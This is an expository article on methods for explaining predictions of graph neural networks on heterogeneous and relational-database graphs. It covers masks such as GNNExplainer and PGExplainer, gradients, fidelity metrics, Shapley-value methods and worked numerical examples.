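# Explaining which links, paths and relation types drive predictions on heterogeneous graphs

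## Graphs with several kinds of links, and what it means to explain a prediction

A heterogeneous graph is a network with more than one type of node or link. A typical example is a graph of scientific publishing, whose nodes are papers, authors and keywords. Its links show who wrote each paper, which earlier papers it cites and which keywords describe it. Networks of drugs, genes and diseases have the same form, as do a shop's records of customers, orders and products. Researchers train machine learning models on such graphs to predict missing information, such as a paper's field or a disease that an existing drug might treat.

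A model of this kind may combine hundreds of links into a single score. The score comes without reasons, which the people who have to act on it usually want. *GraphFramEx* (Amara, Ying and colleagues, 2022) uses a graph from the online marketplace eBay that connects 207,749 transactions to their buyer accounts, payment tokens, email addresses and shipping addresses. Only 3,081 of the transactions were fraudulent. When a model flags a transaction in such a graph, an analyst needs to know whether the flag rests on a payment token that earlier frauds also used or on something innocent, such as a shared address. Explaining the prediction means finding the part of the graph it rests on, and most of the difficulty is in defining "rests on" exactly.

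### Relations and meta-paths

A relation is a type of link, such as "written by", and a link is one instance of it, such as the connection between a paper and one of its authors. Jiang, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Is Meta-Path Attention an Explanation?*, define a heterogeneous graph by its sets of nodes, links, node types $\mathcal{T}$ and relations $\mathcal{R}$. Every node has one type and every link has one relation, and the graph is heterogeneous if $|\mathcal{T}| > 1$ or $|\mathcal{R}| > 1$. The distinction between relations and links matters because an explanation can be about either. It might attribute a prediction about a paper to the "written by" relation as a whole, or to the paper's link to one author.

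Many informative connections are indirect. Two papers may have no link between them and still share an author. A meta-path is a sequence of node types and relations that names one such kind of connection:

$$\text{paper} \xrightarrow{\text{written by}} \text{author} \xrightarrow{\text{wrote}} \text{paper}$$

The meta-path paper–author–paper joins papers with a common author, and paper–keyword–paper joins papers with a common keyword. Sun, Han and colleagues introduced meta-paths in *PathSim* (2011) to measure how similar two nodes are. The choice of meta-path can matter a good deal. *Heterogeneous Graph Attention Network* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of *The Terminator*, which movie–actor–movie joins to *The Terminator 2* through Arnold Schwarzenegger, while movie–year–movie joins it to *Birdy* because both date from 1984. The first connection is the better guide to the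 film's genre. The paper's model learns an attention weight for each meta-path. People often read these weights as an explanation, although Jiang and colleagues found that the weights do not always track how much a meta-path matters to the prediction.

### From database tables to a graph

Much of the world's heterogeneous data sits in relational databases, which store it in separate tables. Each row has a primary key, an identifier unique within its table. A row refers to a row in another table by storing that row's primary key in a column called a foreign key. *Relational Deep Learning* (Fey, Hu and colleagues, 2023) turns a database into a heterogeneous graph by making every row a node and every foreign-key entry a link to the row it refers to. A node's type is given by its table, and its features are the numbers or text in the row's remaining columns. The tables also form a much smaller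 graph, the schema graph, which has one node per table and determines which node types and relations the large graph can contain.

In a database with a table of papers and a table of authors, a paper can have several authors and an author several papers, so a single foreign-key column in either table cannot record these links. The usual solution is a junction table, which has one row for each pairing of a paper with one of its authors. Under the rule above, each of these rows also becomes a node, between the paper and the author. *Beyond Foreign-Key Connectivity* (Cohen-Shapira, 2026) recommends keeping such nodes by default, and collapsing them into direct links only where the row has no independent identity and takes part in no other relation.

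Collapsing junction rows into direct links changes what an explanation can look like. In the collapsed graph, paper–author–paper is two links long. With the junction rows kept, the same connection is four links long, and removing either of the two links around a junction row cuts the same authorship. Two analysts with the same database can therefore get different lists of "important links" because they built the graph differently. The graph of papers below uses direct links.

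### How a relational network computes a prediction

A graph neural network (GNN) computes a vector for each node by repeatedly combining the vectors of its neighbours. If it treated all neighbours alike, it would lose the difference between an author and a keyword. Schlichtkrull, van den Berg and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling Relational Data with Graph Convolutional Networks*, solved this by giving each relation its own weight matrix. Their model, the R-GCN, updates the vector $h$ of a node in two steps:

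$$\bar{h}_r = \frac{1}{c_r} \sum_{j \in N_r} h_j \qquad \text{and then} \qquad h' = \sigma\Big( W_0\, h + \sum_r W_r\, \bar{h}_r \Big)$$

The first step gathers the neighbours, one relation at a time. The set $N_r$ holds the neighbours that relation $r$ joins to the node, and $h_j$ is the current vector of neighbour $j$. The constant $c_r$ keeps the sum from becoming huge when a node has many neighbours. It is often set to the number of neighbours under that relation, which makes $\bar{h}_r$ the average of their vectors. The second step produces the node's new vector $h'$. The matrix $W_r$, learned in training, transforms $\bar{h}_r$, and $W_0$ transforms the node's own previous vector so that it also contributes to $h'$. The function $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative entries with zero. One round of these two steps is a layer, and each layer has its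 own matrices.

For a paper with two authors, two citations and one keyword, one layer averages the two author vectors and multiplies the result by the matrix for "written by". It does the same for the cited papers and the keyword, each with its own matrix. It then adds these results to the transformed vector of the paper itself and applies $\sigma$. Every relation also has an inverse with a separate matrix, so "cites" and "cited by" count as two relations and information can flow along a link in both directions.

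Using one matrix per relation requires many parameters when there are hundreds of relations, and a rare relation has few links to learn from. Schlichtkrull and colleagues therefore also build the matrices as weighted sums of a few shared ones, $W_r = \sum_b a_{rb} V_b$, where only the coefficients $a_{rb}$ differ between relations.

The R-GCN is now an old design. In *RELGNN*, Chen, Kanatsoulis and Leskovec (2025) criticise standard heterogeneous GNNs because, on graphs built from databases, they need two layers to pass information through a junction row and mix in unrelated neighbours on the way. Their network passes the message across the row in a single step. It beat all the baselines on 27 of 30 prediction tasks, and on 15 of the 30 it improved on a standard heterogeneous GNN by more than 4%. It still uses the R-GCN's basic scheme, in which vectors travel along typed links and the nodes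 add them up.

Each layer moves information by one link. A two-layer network can use a paper's authors and their other papers, but not the keywords of those other papers, which are three links away unless a shorter route also leads to them. The part of the graph within reach is the computation graph. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019), the first general explainer for GNNs, relies on the fact that, given the trained network, the computation graph and its node features fully determine the prediction, so an explanation needs nothing outside them. The relevant region is often even smaller. Fey and colleagues let each node collect only a limited number of neighbours, and only rows that were already in the database at the time the prediction is for.

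Two tasks recur in this literature. In node classification, the model turns a node's final vector into a score for each class. For example, Wang and colleagues sorted 3,025 papers into databases, wireless communication and data mining, using a graph that also contained 5,835 authors and 56 subjects. In link prediction, the model estimates whether two nodes are joined by a link that is missing from the data. It uses the final vectors of both nodes, so the computation graph covers the surroundings of both nodes.

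A knowledge graph embedding handles link prediction without passing any messages. A knowledge graph is a heterogeneous graph stored as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Mikhail Baryshnikov, educated at, Vaganova Academy). The embedding learns a vector for each entity and each relation and scores a triple from these vectors alone. In DistMult, one of the simplest such models, the score is

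$$f(s, r, o) = e_s^{\top} R_r\, e_o = \sum_k e_{s,k}\, r_k\, e_{o,k}$$

where $e_s$ and $e_o$ are the vectors of subject and object, and $R_r$ is a matrix with the relation's vector $r$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Training pushes the scores of known triples above those of corrupted ones, in which a random entity replaces the subject or the object. Since no neighbours appear in the formula, deleting a link after training leaves every score exactly as it was. The evidence went into the vectors during training, and an explanation has to look for it there. Schlichtkrull and colleagues also combined the two approaches, with an R-GCN to compute the entity vectors and DistMult to score them, and in that case there is a computation graph again.

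### Sufficient and necessary explanations

An explainer takes a trained model, called the explained model, and one of its predictions, and returns the parts of the graph said to drive that prediction. The explanation is post-hoc if the explainer works after training and leaves the model unchanged. A self-explaining model outputs an explanation together with its prediction; *A Self-Explainable Heterogeneous GNN for Relational Deep Learning* (2024) presents one for graphs built from databases. In *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020) call a model "interpretable" if it provides understandable reasons itself, as a decision tree does, and "explainable" if it remains a black box that post-hoc methods might explain. Other authors use the two words interchangeably.

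Most explainers return a mask, a set of weights between 0 and 1 that set how much of each link to keep. Keeping only the links with the highest weights gives a small subgraph. This explanation is sufficient if the subgraph alone preserves the prediction, and necessary if removing the subgraph from the graph changes the prediction. Tan and colleagues (2022) call the search for sufficient explanations factual reasoning and the search for necessary ones counterfactual reasoning. In the strict sense, a counterfactual explanation is a smallest change to the graph that would change the prediction.

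The usual measures of the two properties are Fidelity+ for necessity and Fidelity- for sufficiency. Over $N$ predictions, the definitions of Yuan and colleagues come to

$$\text{Fidelity+} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_i \big[\, \text{class}(G_i \setminus E_i) \neq \text{class}(G_i) \,\big]$$

$$\text{Fidelity-} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_i \big[\, \text{class}(E_i) \neq \text{class}(G_i) \,\big]$$

In these formulas, $G_i$ is the whole graph behind prediction $i$, $E_i$ is the explanation, and $G_i \setminus E_i$ is everything except the explanation. The class of each is the one the model outputs when it is given only that part. A square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Fidelity+ is the share of predictions that change when we remove the explanation, and higher is better. Fidelity- is the share that change when we keep only the explanation, and lower is better.

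A second version replaces the classes with $p$, the probability the model gives to the original class:

$$\text{Fidelity+}^{prob} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_i \big( p(G_i) - p(G_i \setminus E_i) \big)$$

and likewise for Fidelity-, with $E_i$ in place of $G_i \setminus E_i$. This version also registers changes too small to flip the class.

Neither score penalises large explanations. Returning the entire computation graph gives a perfect Fidelity- of 0, because nothing is missing, and usually a high Fidelity+ as well, because removing the explanation leaves nothing. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend comparing explainers at equal sparsity, the share of the graph that the explanation leaves out. This is still done in recent work. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026), for example, reports both scores at matched sparsity.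 Amara and colleagues proposed combining the two scores into a characterization score, which with equal weights is the harmonic mean of Fidelity+ and 1 minus Fidelity-. An explanation has to do well on both to get a high value.

The scores also need a baseline, because the score of randomly picked links varies between datasets. In the experiments of Yuan and colleagues, such links reached a Fidelity+ of 0.49 on one synthetic dataset and 0.09 on a dataset of sentences, at the same sparsity. The scores can also mislead. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) showed that deleting half of a correct explanation sometimes raises the original Fidelity+.

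### A paper with five links

A small example makes the definitions concrete. A model classes a paper as "databases" if its score is above 0. The score starts at -0.9, and each of the paper's five links adds a fixed contribution:

| Link | Contribution |
|---|---|
| author a1 | +1.2 |
| author a2 | +0.3 |
| citation c1 | +0.8 |
| citation c2 | -0.5 |
| keyword k1 | +0.4 |

The total is 1.3, so the model classes the paper as "databases". Removing a link means dropping its contribution.

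Author a1 has the largest contribution. With a1 alone, the score is -0.9 + 1.2 = 0.3, which is above 0, so a1 is sufficient. But a1 is not necessary, because the paper still scores 1.3 - 1.2 = 0.1 without it and the class stays the same.

Citation c1 and keyword k1 together do just as well. They give -0.9 + 0.8 + 0.4 = 0.3, and they share no link with the first explanation.

| Links in the explanation | Score from these alone | Score without them | Sufficient? | Necessary? |
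|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | yes | no |
| c1, k1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | yes | no |
| c1, a2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | yes | no |
| a1, c2 | -0.2 | 0.6 | no | no |
| a1, c1 | 1.1 | -0.7 | yes | yes |

One prediction can therefore have several correct explanations. If one explainer returns a1 and another returns c1 with k1, their explanations share no links, but both are correct about the model. Fidelity doesn't distinguish them. If a logistic function turns scores into probabilities, the model gives "databases" a probability of 0.786 with all the links, 0.525 without a1 and 0.574 with a1 alone. So the probability version of Fidelity+ is 0.26 and that of Fidelity- is 0.21, and c1 with k1 gets the same values. Only size separates the two explanations, since the first has one link and the second has two. Amara and colleagues note more generally that a "why" question often has many alternative answers.

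The fourth row of the table shows that adding a link to a sufficient explanation can make it insufficient. Here a1 is sufficient alone but not with c2, because c2 counts against the class. For the same reason, the probability version of Fidelity- can be negative. If an explanation keeps every link except c2, the score rises to 1.8 and the model assigns the class a higher probability than it does with the whole graph.

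Every necessary explanation in this example is also sufficient, but that depends on the numbers. If the starting value were -2.0 instead of -0.9, the total would be 0.2 and the class would still be "databases". But a1 alone would give only -0.8, and the paper without a1 would score -1.0, so a1 would be necessary but no longer sufficient. It therefore helps to know which of the two properties an explainer was looking for when reading a published explanation. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* argues that even then, each kind can fail to reveal everything a model treats as important. With the original starting value of -0.9, for example, a reader told only that "a1 is sufficient" learns nothing about c1, which contributes two thirds as much as a1.

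The example is easier than a real network partly because its contributions add up. In an R-GCN that averages over neighbours, a1 and a2 each carry half the weight of the "written by" relation, and removing a1 doubles the weight of a2. The nonlinear function $\sigma$ causes further interactions. Ying and colleagues describe tasks in which a link matters only if another path closes a cycle with it, so neither has a separate contribution. Checking every combination of links is also impractical, because each additional link doubles the number of subsets. The five links in the example already have 32 subsets, 19 of which keep this paper in "databases".

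## Scoring individual links with masks, gradients and Shapley values

A computation graph with a few dozen links has too many subsets of links to check one by one. Most explainers therefore score every link and return the links that score highest. The score can come from a mask that an optimiser adjusts, from a derivative of the model's output, or from an average over a sample of subsets. These methods can rank the links differently for the same model and prediction.

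### Learning a mask for one prediction

GNNExplainer, which Ying and colleagues published in 2019, replaces the choice between keeping and dropping a link with a weight that can vary smoothly. The explained model stays fixed throughout. The procedure has five steps:

1. Take the computation graph of the prediction and give each link $e$ an adjustable number $M_e$.
2. Convert this number into a weight between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, $m_e = \sigma(M_e)$, and multiply every message along the link by the weight.
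3. Run the model on the weighted graph and compute a loss, which is low if the model still makes the original prediction from few links.
4. Use gradient descent to change all the numbers $M_e$ slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat steps 2 to 4 many times.
5. Discard the links whose weights fall below a cut-off. The remaining links are the explanation.

The full objective is

$$\min_M \; -\log P\big(y \mid A \odot \sigma(M)\big) \;+\; \alpha_1 \sum_e m_e \;+\; \alpha_2\, H(m)$$

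Here $A$ is the set of links in the computation graph, $\odot$ multiplies each link by its weight, and $P(y \mid \cdot)$ is the model's probability for class $y$. The first term is small when the weighted graph preserves the prediction, so GNNExplainer searches for sufficient explanations. Finding deletions that flip a prediction requires a different loss. The second term penalises the size of the explanation. The third is the entropy of the weights, the average of $-m_e \log m_e - (1-m_e)\log(1-m_e)$ over the links. It is highest when every weight is 0.5 and zero when every weight is 0 or 1, so minimising it pushes the weights towards 0 or 1.

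Ying and colleagues derive the first term from information theory. They look for the subgraph with the highest mutual information with the prediction, meaning the one that, once known, leaves the least uncertainty about the model's output. Moving from whole subgraphs to a single weighted graph requires a convexity assumption that neural networks do not satisfy. The justification for the final method therefore comes from their experiments, in which gradient descent with the penalties often found a good explanation.

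The paper with five links from the previous section illustrates the size penalty. Author a1 and citation c1 support its class most strongly, and citation c2 counts against it. We again use a logistic function to turn the score into a probability, and we leave out the entropy term. With $\alpha_1 = 0.12$, the best mask gives a1 and c1 a weight of 1 and the other links 0. With $\alpha_1 = 0.005$, it keeps all four links that support the class and drops only c2. The model is the same in both cases, so the difference in length comes from the analyst's choice of $\alpha_1$.

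The weight of c2 is 0 under both settings. A link with no influence would also get 0, because the size penalty would remove it. The mask therefore does not distinguish links that are evidence against the class from irrelevant links.

GNNExplainer can learn a second mask for node features. Ying and colleagues replace masked features with values drawn at random from the data rather than with zero, because zero may itself be an informative value.

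GNNExplainer was tested on artificial graphs with small planted patterns, such as five nodes in the shape of a house. Nodes were labelled by their position in the pattern, so the pattern's links serve as the correct explanation. GNNExplainer was 17.1% more accurate on average than gradients and attention weights, and 43.0% more accurate on the hardest dataset, where the pattern was a grid of nine nodes. The artificial graphs had only one type of link.

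### The same mask on a typed graph

Extending the mask to several relations takes little work. Ying and colleagues note in a footnote that the mask gets one layer of weights for each link type. DGL's *HeteroGNNExplainer*, an implementation in a widely used software library for GNNs, minimises

$$L(m, f) \;+\; \alpha_1 \sum_r \sum_{e \in E_r} m_e \;+\; \beta_1 \sum_k f_k \;+\; \alpha_2\, H(m) \;+\; \beta_2\, H(f)$$

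where $L$ measures how far the masked prediction is from the original one, $E_r$ holds the links of relation $r$, and $f_k$ is the weight of feature $k$ in the feature mask $f$. The default penalties are 0.005 and 1.0 for the links and 1.0 and 0.1 for the features, and the default run has 100 rounds of gradient descent. The output is a separate list of link weights for every relation and a separate list of feature weights for every node type.

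The library's documentation illustrates this with a toy graph of three users, two games and four "plays" links, each with an inverse. In the printed output, the link from the first user to the first game has a weight of 0.18, and its inverse has a weight of 0.89. The node features are random, so the values themselves are not meaningful, but the example shows that a single fact in the database, such as this user playing this game, can have two scores. An analyst who wants one score has to decide whether to take the higher one, add them or force them to be equal during the optimisation.

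The objective also has no term for a relation as a whole, so measuring how much "written by" matters requires combining the weights of its links. A sum favours relations with many links, and an average can hide one decisive link among many useless ones. A mask that accounts for types can still give a poor explanation, and on models that use meta-paths, some explainers do worse than random masks.

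### One network that produces all the masks

GNNExplainer starts from scratch for each prediction, which is slow if an analyst has thousands of flagged transactions to review. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, introduced PGExplainer, which trains one small neural network to produce the masks for all predictions. To explain the prediction for node $v$, this network scores the link between nodes $i$ and $j$ as

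$$\omega_{ij} = \text{MLP}\big([z_i;\, z_j;\, z_v]\big)$$

where $z_i$, $z_j$ and $z_v$ are the vectors that the explained model has computed for the three nodes, the semicolons join them into one long vector, and MLP is a standard feed-forward network. Including $z_v$ allows the same link to matter for one node and not for another.

During training, PGExplainer turns the scores into random masks. It draws a number $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1 for each link and sets the link's weight to

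$$\hat{e}_{ij} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log \epsilon - \log(1-\epsilon) + \omega_{ij}}{\tau}\right)$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how close the weights are to 0 or 1. As $\tau$ approaches 0, nearly every weight becomes one or the other, and the probability of a 1 is $\sigma(\omega_{ij})$. At higher temperatures the weights vary smoothly, which gives gradient descent a usable gradient. The training loss compares the model's predictions on the masked graphs with its original predictions, summed over many nodes and several random masks per node, and adds penalties on size and entropy as before.

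Once trained, the network can explain a new prediction in a single pass over the links. PGExplainer explained new instances up to 108 times faster than GNNExplainer, excluding the initial training time. It also recovered planted patterns better, improving AUC by up to 13.0% for node classification and 24.7% for graph classification. AUC here is the chance that a link from the pattern scores higher than a link from outside it.

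One test used molecules that the model had to classify as mutagenic or not. GNNExplainer highlighted carbon rings and part of a nitro group (NO₂), whereas PGExplainer highlighted both nitro groups. Luo and colleagues count this as a success for PGExplainer, because carbon rings appear in both classes and so cannot separate them. Ying and colleagues had counted the carbon ring as a correct finding in their paper. The two groups disagree about the chemistry, and neither judgment shows which atoms the trained model relied on.

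The scoring formula doesn't include the relation type. If an author both wrote and reviewed a paper, the two links get the same score because they join the same pair of nodes. Adding the relation type as an input to the network would fix this, and a version for typed graphs needs this or a similar change.

### Gradients, and what masks share with them

A gradient score measures how quickly the model's output changes as the weight of a link moves away from 1:

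$$\text{Grad}(i,j) = \frac{\partial\, \Phi(v; G)}{\partial\, \omega_{ij}}$$

Here $\Phi(v; G)$ is the output for node $v$ on graph $G$, and $\omega_{ij}$ now stands for the weight of the link. One backward pass through the model gives the scores of all links at once. Occlusion instead removes a link, runs the model again and records the difference in output, so it needs one run per link. In the example with five links, both scores equal the link's contribution because the contributions are added together. In a deeper network the scores can differ, since the gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in the link's weight, while occlusion measures the effect of removing the link completely.

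Gradient descent on a mask uses the same derivatives as gradient-based explainers. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for a GNN with one linear layer, GNNExplainer's ideal explanation consists of exactly the links with a positive gradient. For other networks, it proves that a link's best weight is 1 if its gradient is positive at every weight between 0 and 1, and 0 if its gradient is negative at every weight. In both cases, the mask reflects the sign of the gradient but not its size.

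Their first experiment used graphs of 2,000 nodes, ten of them red, ten blue and the rest grey. A one-layer network had to predict whether a node had more red or more blue neighbours. Keeping every link with a gradient above 0.001 gave nearly the same masks as GNNExplainer, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998 (1 means that two masks are proportional). GNNExplainer gave a weight of 0 both to links that counted against the prediction and to links to grey nodes, which had no bearing on it.

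This result also suggests a remedy, which is to run GNNExplainer a second time with the opposite class as its target, so that it keeps the evidence against the original prediction. When He and colleagues subtracted the second mask from the first, the result had a similarity of 0.974 with the raw gradients, which take one backward pass to compute instead of two optimisations.

The match is weaker for deeper networks. On a task where a four-layer network had to find the distance to the nearest infected node, the similarity between GNNExplainer and the positive-gradient rule was 0.847. The proofs mostly cover linear networks with two classes. They also treat one link at a time, so they do not cover links that matter only in combination. Still, for a shallow node classifier, an analyst has good reason to compute the gradients first and then check what a learned mask adds.

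Gradients can also show in which layer of the network a link matters. A two-layer network uses each link once per layer, and each use can have its own gradient. Multiplying the derivatives along a chain of links gives a score for the whole path. An algorithm by He and colleagues finds the highest-scoring path exactly, without listing all the paths. On the infection task, it recovered 99.07% of the true infection paths in about the same time that an earlier approximate method took to recover 91.12%.

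### From soft weights to a list of links

GNNExplainer's optimiser evaluates a weighted graph, but the analyst gets a list of links, which may not preserve the prediction even if the weighted graph does. Suppose a model classes a paper as "databases" if its links contribute more than 0.5 in total, and the paper has three links that contribute 0.4 each. A soft mask that gives every link a weight of 0.5 produces a total of 0.6 and preserves the class. A cut-off just above 0.5 removes all three links, and keeping only one of them leaves 0.4, so neither list preserves the class.

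The entropy penalty discourages such masks by pushing weights above 0.5 towards 1 and weights below 0.5 towards 0, regardless of what each link contributes. If the penalty is strong, a weight's random starting value can determine whether the link ends up in the explanation. PGExplainer is less prone to this when its temperature is low, because its network then trains on masks whose weights are already close to 0 or 1.

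A harder problem arises when a link's effect changes direction as its weight goes from 0 to 1. If the gradient is positive at low weights and negative at high ones, the best weight lies in between, and either keeping or deleting the link gives a worse result. He et al. checked how often the gradient changes sign by lowering each link's weight from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.05. It did so for only a small percentage of links in node classification, but for almost all of them in graph classification. Rounding a soft mask is therefore much safer for node classification.

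In networks that average over neighbours, giving a link a weight of 0 can also produce a different result from deleting it. The example model in DGL's documentation multiplies each message by its weight and then averages over all the neighbours under that relation, including those with a weight of 0. If a paper has two authors, a1 and a2, a weight of 0 on the link to a2 leaves half of a1's vector, while deleting that link leaves all of it because the average then covers only a1. So even a mask of exact zeros and ones does not always give the same prediction as the subgraph it describes.

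*NICE* (Luo, Yin and colleagues, 2026) identifies another problem with multiplying messages by weights. A weight below 1 shrinks the message as well as weakening its content, and the shrinkage accumulates from layer to layer. The model then receives much smaller vectors than it did in training, so a change in its prediction may be due to the missing information or merely to the smaller scale.

Their alternative replaces part of the message with noise of the same size. For a message $\mathbf{m}$ and a weight $\rho$ between 0 and 1, the network receives

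$$\sqrt{\rho}\;\mathbf{m} + \sqrt{1-\rho}\;\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$$

where $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ points in a random direction and has the same length as $\mathbf{m}$. At $\rho = 1$ the message is intact, and at $\rho = 0$ it is pure noise. The square roots keep the squared length the same on average, since $\rho$ and $1-\rho$ add up to 1 and the random direction is as likely to point with the message as against it.

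NICE then learns one weight per link. Its loss penalises the average drop in the log-probability of the original class, the variation of that drop between noise samples, and the sum of the weights. A final step computes each link's score by moving gradually from pure noise to the learned weights and adding up how much the link reduces the prediction loss along the way.

The tests covered eight datasets of molecules with known explanations. Compared with the strongest other explainer, NICE improved recall (the share of correct links it found) by 8.67% on average, and AUC by 7.57%. On F1 (which combines recall with the share of returned links that are correct), PGExplainer ranked third of the ten methods and GNNExplainer eighth.

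A separate experiment isolated the effect of the noise by using the same explanation for masking and noise. On a dataset about counting rings in molecules, keeping the correct links and masking the rest reduced support for the original prediction by 0.57 on a normalised scale, while replacing the rest with noise reduced it by only 0.02. Under noise, however, keeping randomly chosen links reduced it by only 0.04, and on a second dataset the reductions were 0.14 for the correct links and 0.13 for random ones. Noise evidently disturbs the model less than masking, but since this happens whichever links are kept, it does not by itself show that noise is better at finding the important ones. The gains in recall and AUC are stronger evidence for NICE. All of this evidence comes from classifying whole molecules, with no distinction between relations.

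### Links that work together

Suppose two links add 1 to a prediction score when both are present and nothing otherwise. Removing either link lowers the score by 1, so occlusion credits each link with 1, for a total of 2. Adding either link alone to an empty graph credits each with 0, so neither method divides the pair's contribution of 1 sensibly.

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, averages each link's contribution over all the orders in which the links could be added. When two links together add 1 but neither adds anything alone, whichever is added first contributes 0 and the other contributes 1. Each link therefore gets $(0 + 1)/2 = 0.5$, and the two values sum to the pair's contribution of 1. If either link is enough to add 1, removing only one changes nothing, so occlusion gives both a score of 0, but the Shapley value of each is still 0.5.

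For a set of links $F$, the value of link $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the links in $S$ are present. The bracket is what $i$ adds to $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the links in $S$ come before $i$ in a random order.

In the example with five links, the Shapley values for the score are just the contributions. They are more informative for the class, with $v(S) = 1$ if the links in $S$ give "databases" and 0 if they do not:

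| Link | Contribution to the score | Best mask ($\alpha_1 = 0.12$) | Effect on the class of removing it | Shapley value for the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | +1.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.63 |
| a2 | +0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 |
| c1 | +0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0.22 |
| c2 | -0.5 | 0 | 0 | -0.12 |
| k1 | +0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 |

Removing any single link leaves the class unchanged, so occlusion on the class gives every link a score of zero. The Shapley values add up to 1, with a1 receiving most of the total and c2 a negative value. The values for a2 and k1 are equal, although k1 adds more to the score, because the two links change the class equally often.

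The price is the sum over subsets. Fifty links already have about $10^{15}$ of them. One way to approximate the sum is to draw random orders, add the links one at a time in each order, and average what each link adds. Kernel SHAP, the most widely used alternative, draws subsets and fits a linear model that predicts the output from which members are present. The coefficients of this model approximate the Shapley values if each subset of size $|S|$, out of $N$ members, has the weight

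$$\delta(S) = \frac{N-1}{\binom{N}{|S|}\,|S|\,(N-|S|)}$$

This weight is largest for very small and very large subsets, where a single member's effect is easiest to isolate. GNNShap applies the approach to links. It samples subsets of all sizes and runs the model on many of them in parallel on a GPU.

Deciding in advance which links belong together takes less computation. *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces SeeExplainer, which does this. The paper's motivating example is the nitro group, whose links mean little separately. SeeExplainer divides the graph into clusters, or "granular balls", around its best-connected nodes. It then splits a cluster in two whenever the links per node of the two halves add up to more than that of the whole. A chain of four atoms, for instance, has 3/4 of a link per node,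 and each half has 1/2, so the chain splits into two pairs. SeeExplainer next removes each cluster, and each link between clusters, as a unit. The explanation consists of every unit whose removal lowers the output by more than removing a single link does on average.

Chen and colleagues report Fidelity+ minus Fidelity-, so higher is better. On MUTAG, a dataset of molecules, with one common GNN, SeeExplainer scored 64.2 and the best competing method scored 41.3. SeeExplainer's score fell to 16.1 without the links between clusters and to 11.5 without the clusters. These two partial scores add up to only 27.6, well below the full explanation's 64.2, so the parts seem to depend on each other.

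The margin over the competitors is harder to interpret. The comparison averages over explanations that leave out 50% to 90% of the graph. SeeExplainer has no size setting, so it probably returns the same subgraph each time, while the competitors have to meet the size limit. That would explain why its fidelity is almost identical at all these levels, which Chen and colleagues present as stability. Its clusters also depend only on the shape of the graph, so it cannot group two distant links that have a joint effect in the trained model. Like NICE, it has been tested only on whole graphs without relation types.

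### Scores for the columns of a database

Computing Shapley values requires defining what it means for an input to be absent. For a link, a natural definition is that it has been deleted. A table column can't be deleted because the model expects a value, so the usual practice is to fill in values from other rows. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) showed that this often creates inputs that the database rules out.

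In the RelShap example, a loan applicant is 35 years old and has the life stage "middle". Kernel SHAP tests the importance of life stage by replacing it with another applicant's value, which can produce a 35-year-old whose life stage is "older". This combination is impossible because age determines life stage in this database. It is also absent from the training data, so the model's output for it is arbitrary. RelShap derives such rules from the database schema, the query that built the table and the data, and evaluates only combinations that satisfy them. For this applicant, the score of life stage dropped from 0.23 to exactly 0, and age replaced it as the most important feature. Both calculations were exact, so sampling error did not cause the difference.

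In a controlled test, Lee and colleagues built a predictor whose output depended only on age for possible applicants but was distorted for impossible ones. Kernel SHAP broke the rule in 31.8% of the subsets it evaluated, and it ranked life stage first more often as the distortion grew. Two methods that estimate which combinations are realistic still broke the rule in about 5% of cases. RelShap never broke it and always ranked age first. On real datasets, 64% to 93% of the subsets that standard methods evaluated broke at least one rule, depending on the method and on which rules were included.

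Because RelShap obeys the rules, it can give credit to a column that the model never reads. If a model reads only the life stage column, age alone still produces the full effect, because RelShap fills in the correct life stage once age is known. With just these two features, each gets half the credit. RelShap's scores thus measure how informative a column is about the prediction, which is not always the same as how much the model uses it. A rule that holds in a small dataset by coincidence would also distort the scores, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge.

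RelShap works on flattened tables, so in the loan example the applicant's three transactions of 43, 59 and 17 appear only as their total, 119. RelShap can score that total, but not the link to any one transaction. Masking can also produce invalid data in graphs. For example, masking the link between an authorship row and its author leaves an authorship without an author, which a valid database would not contain.

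Levi-Yosefi, Agmon and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning*, keep the tables separate and explain models that run on the full graph. They compared four ways to score columns:

- replacing one column at a time with a constant, such as its average, and measuring how far the predictions move;
- Shapley values from random orders;
- Shapley values from Kernel SHAP;
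- a learned mask, which blends each value with one from a random row of the same table and penalises the number of columns it keeps.

The study covered four databases, with one classification and one regression task for each, and two main types of network. The scores are averages over many predictions and do not explain individual ones. In regression, the first three methods mostly agreed on which columns mattered. For example, all four methods gave the top score to a Formula 1 driver's earlier finishing positions when the task was to predict the next ones. Agreement was much weaker in classification, and the type of task made more difference than the type of network.

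The learned mask's scores often differed from those of the other three methods. In regression, it gave the maximum score to many columns at once. This is consistent with its objective, which is to find a set of columns that suffice together rather than to rank the columns within that set. Fidelity did not always reveal the disagreement. In a task about adverse events in clinical trials, the mask and Kernel SHAP ranked the top fifth of the columns differently but had nearly equal fidelity.

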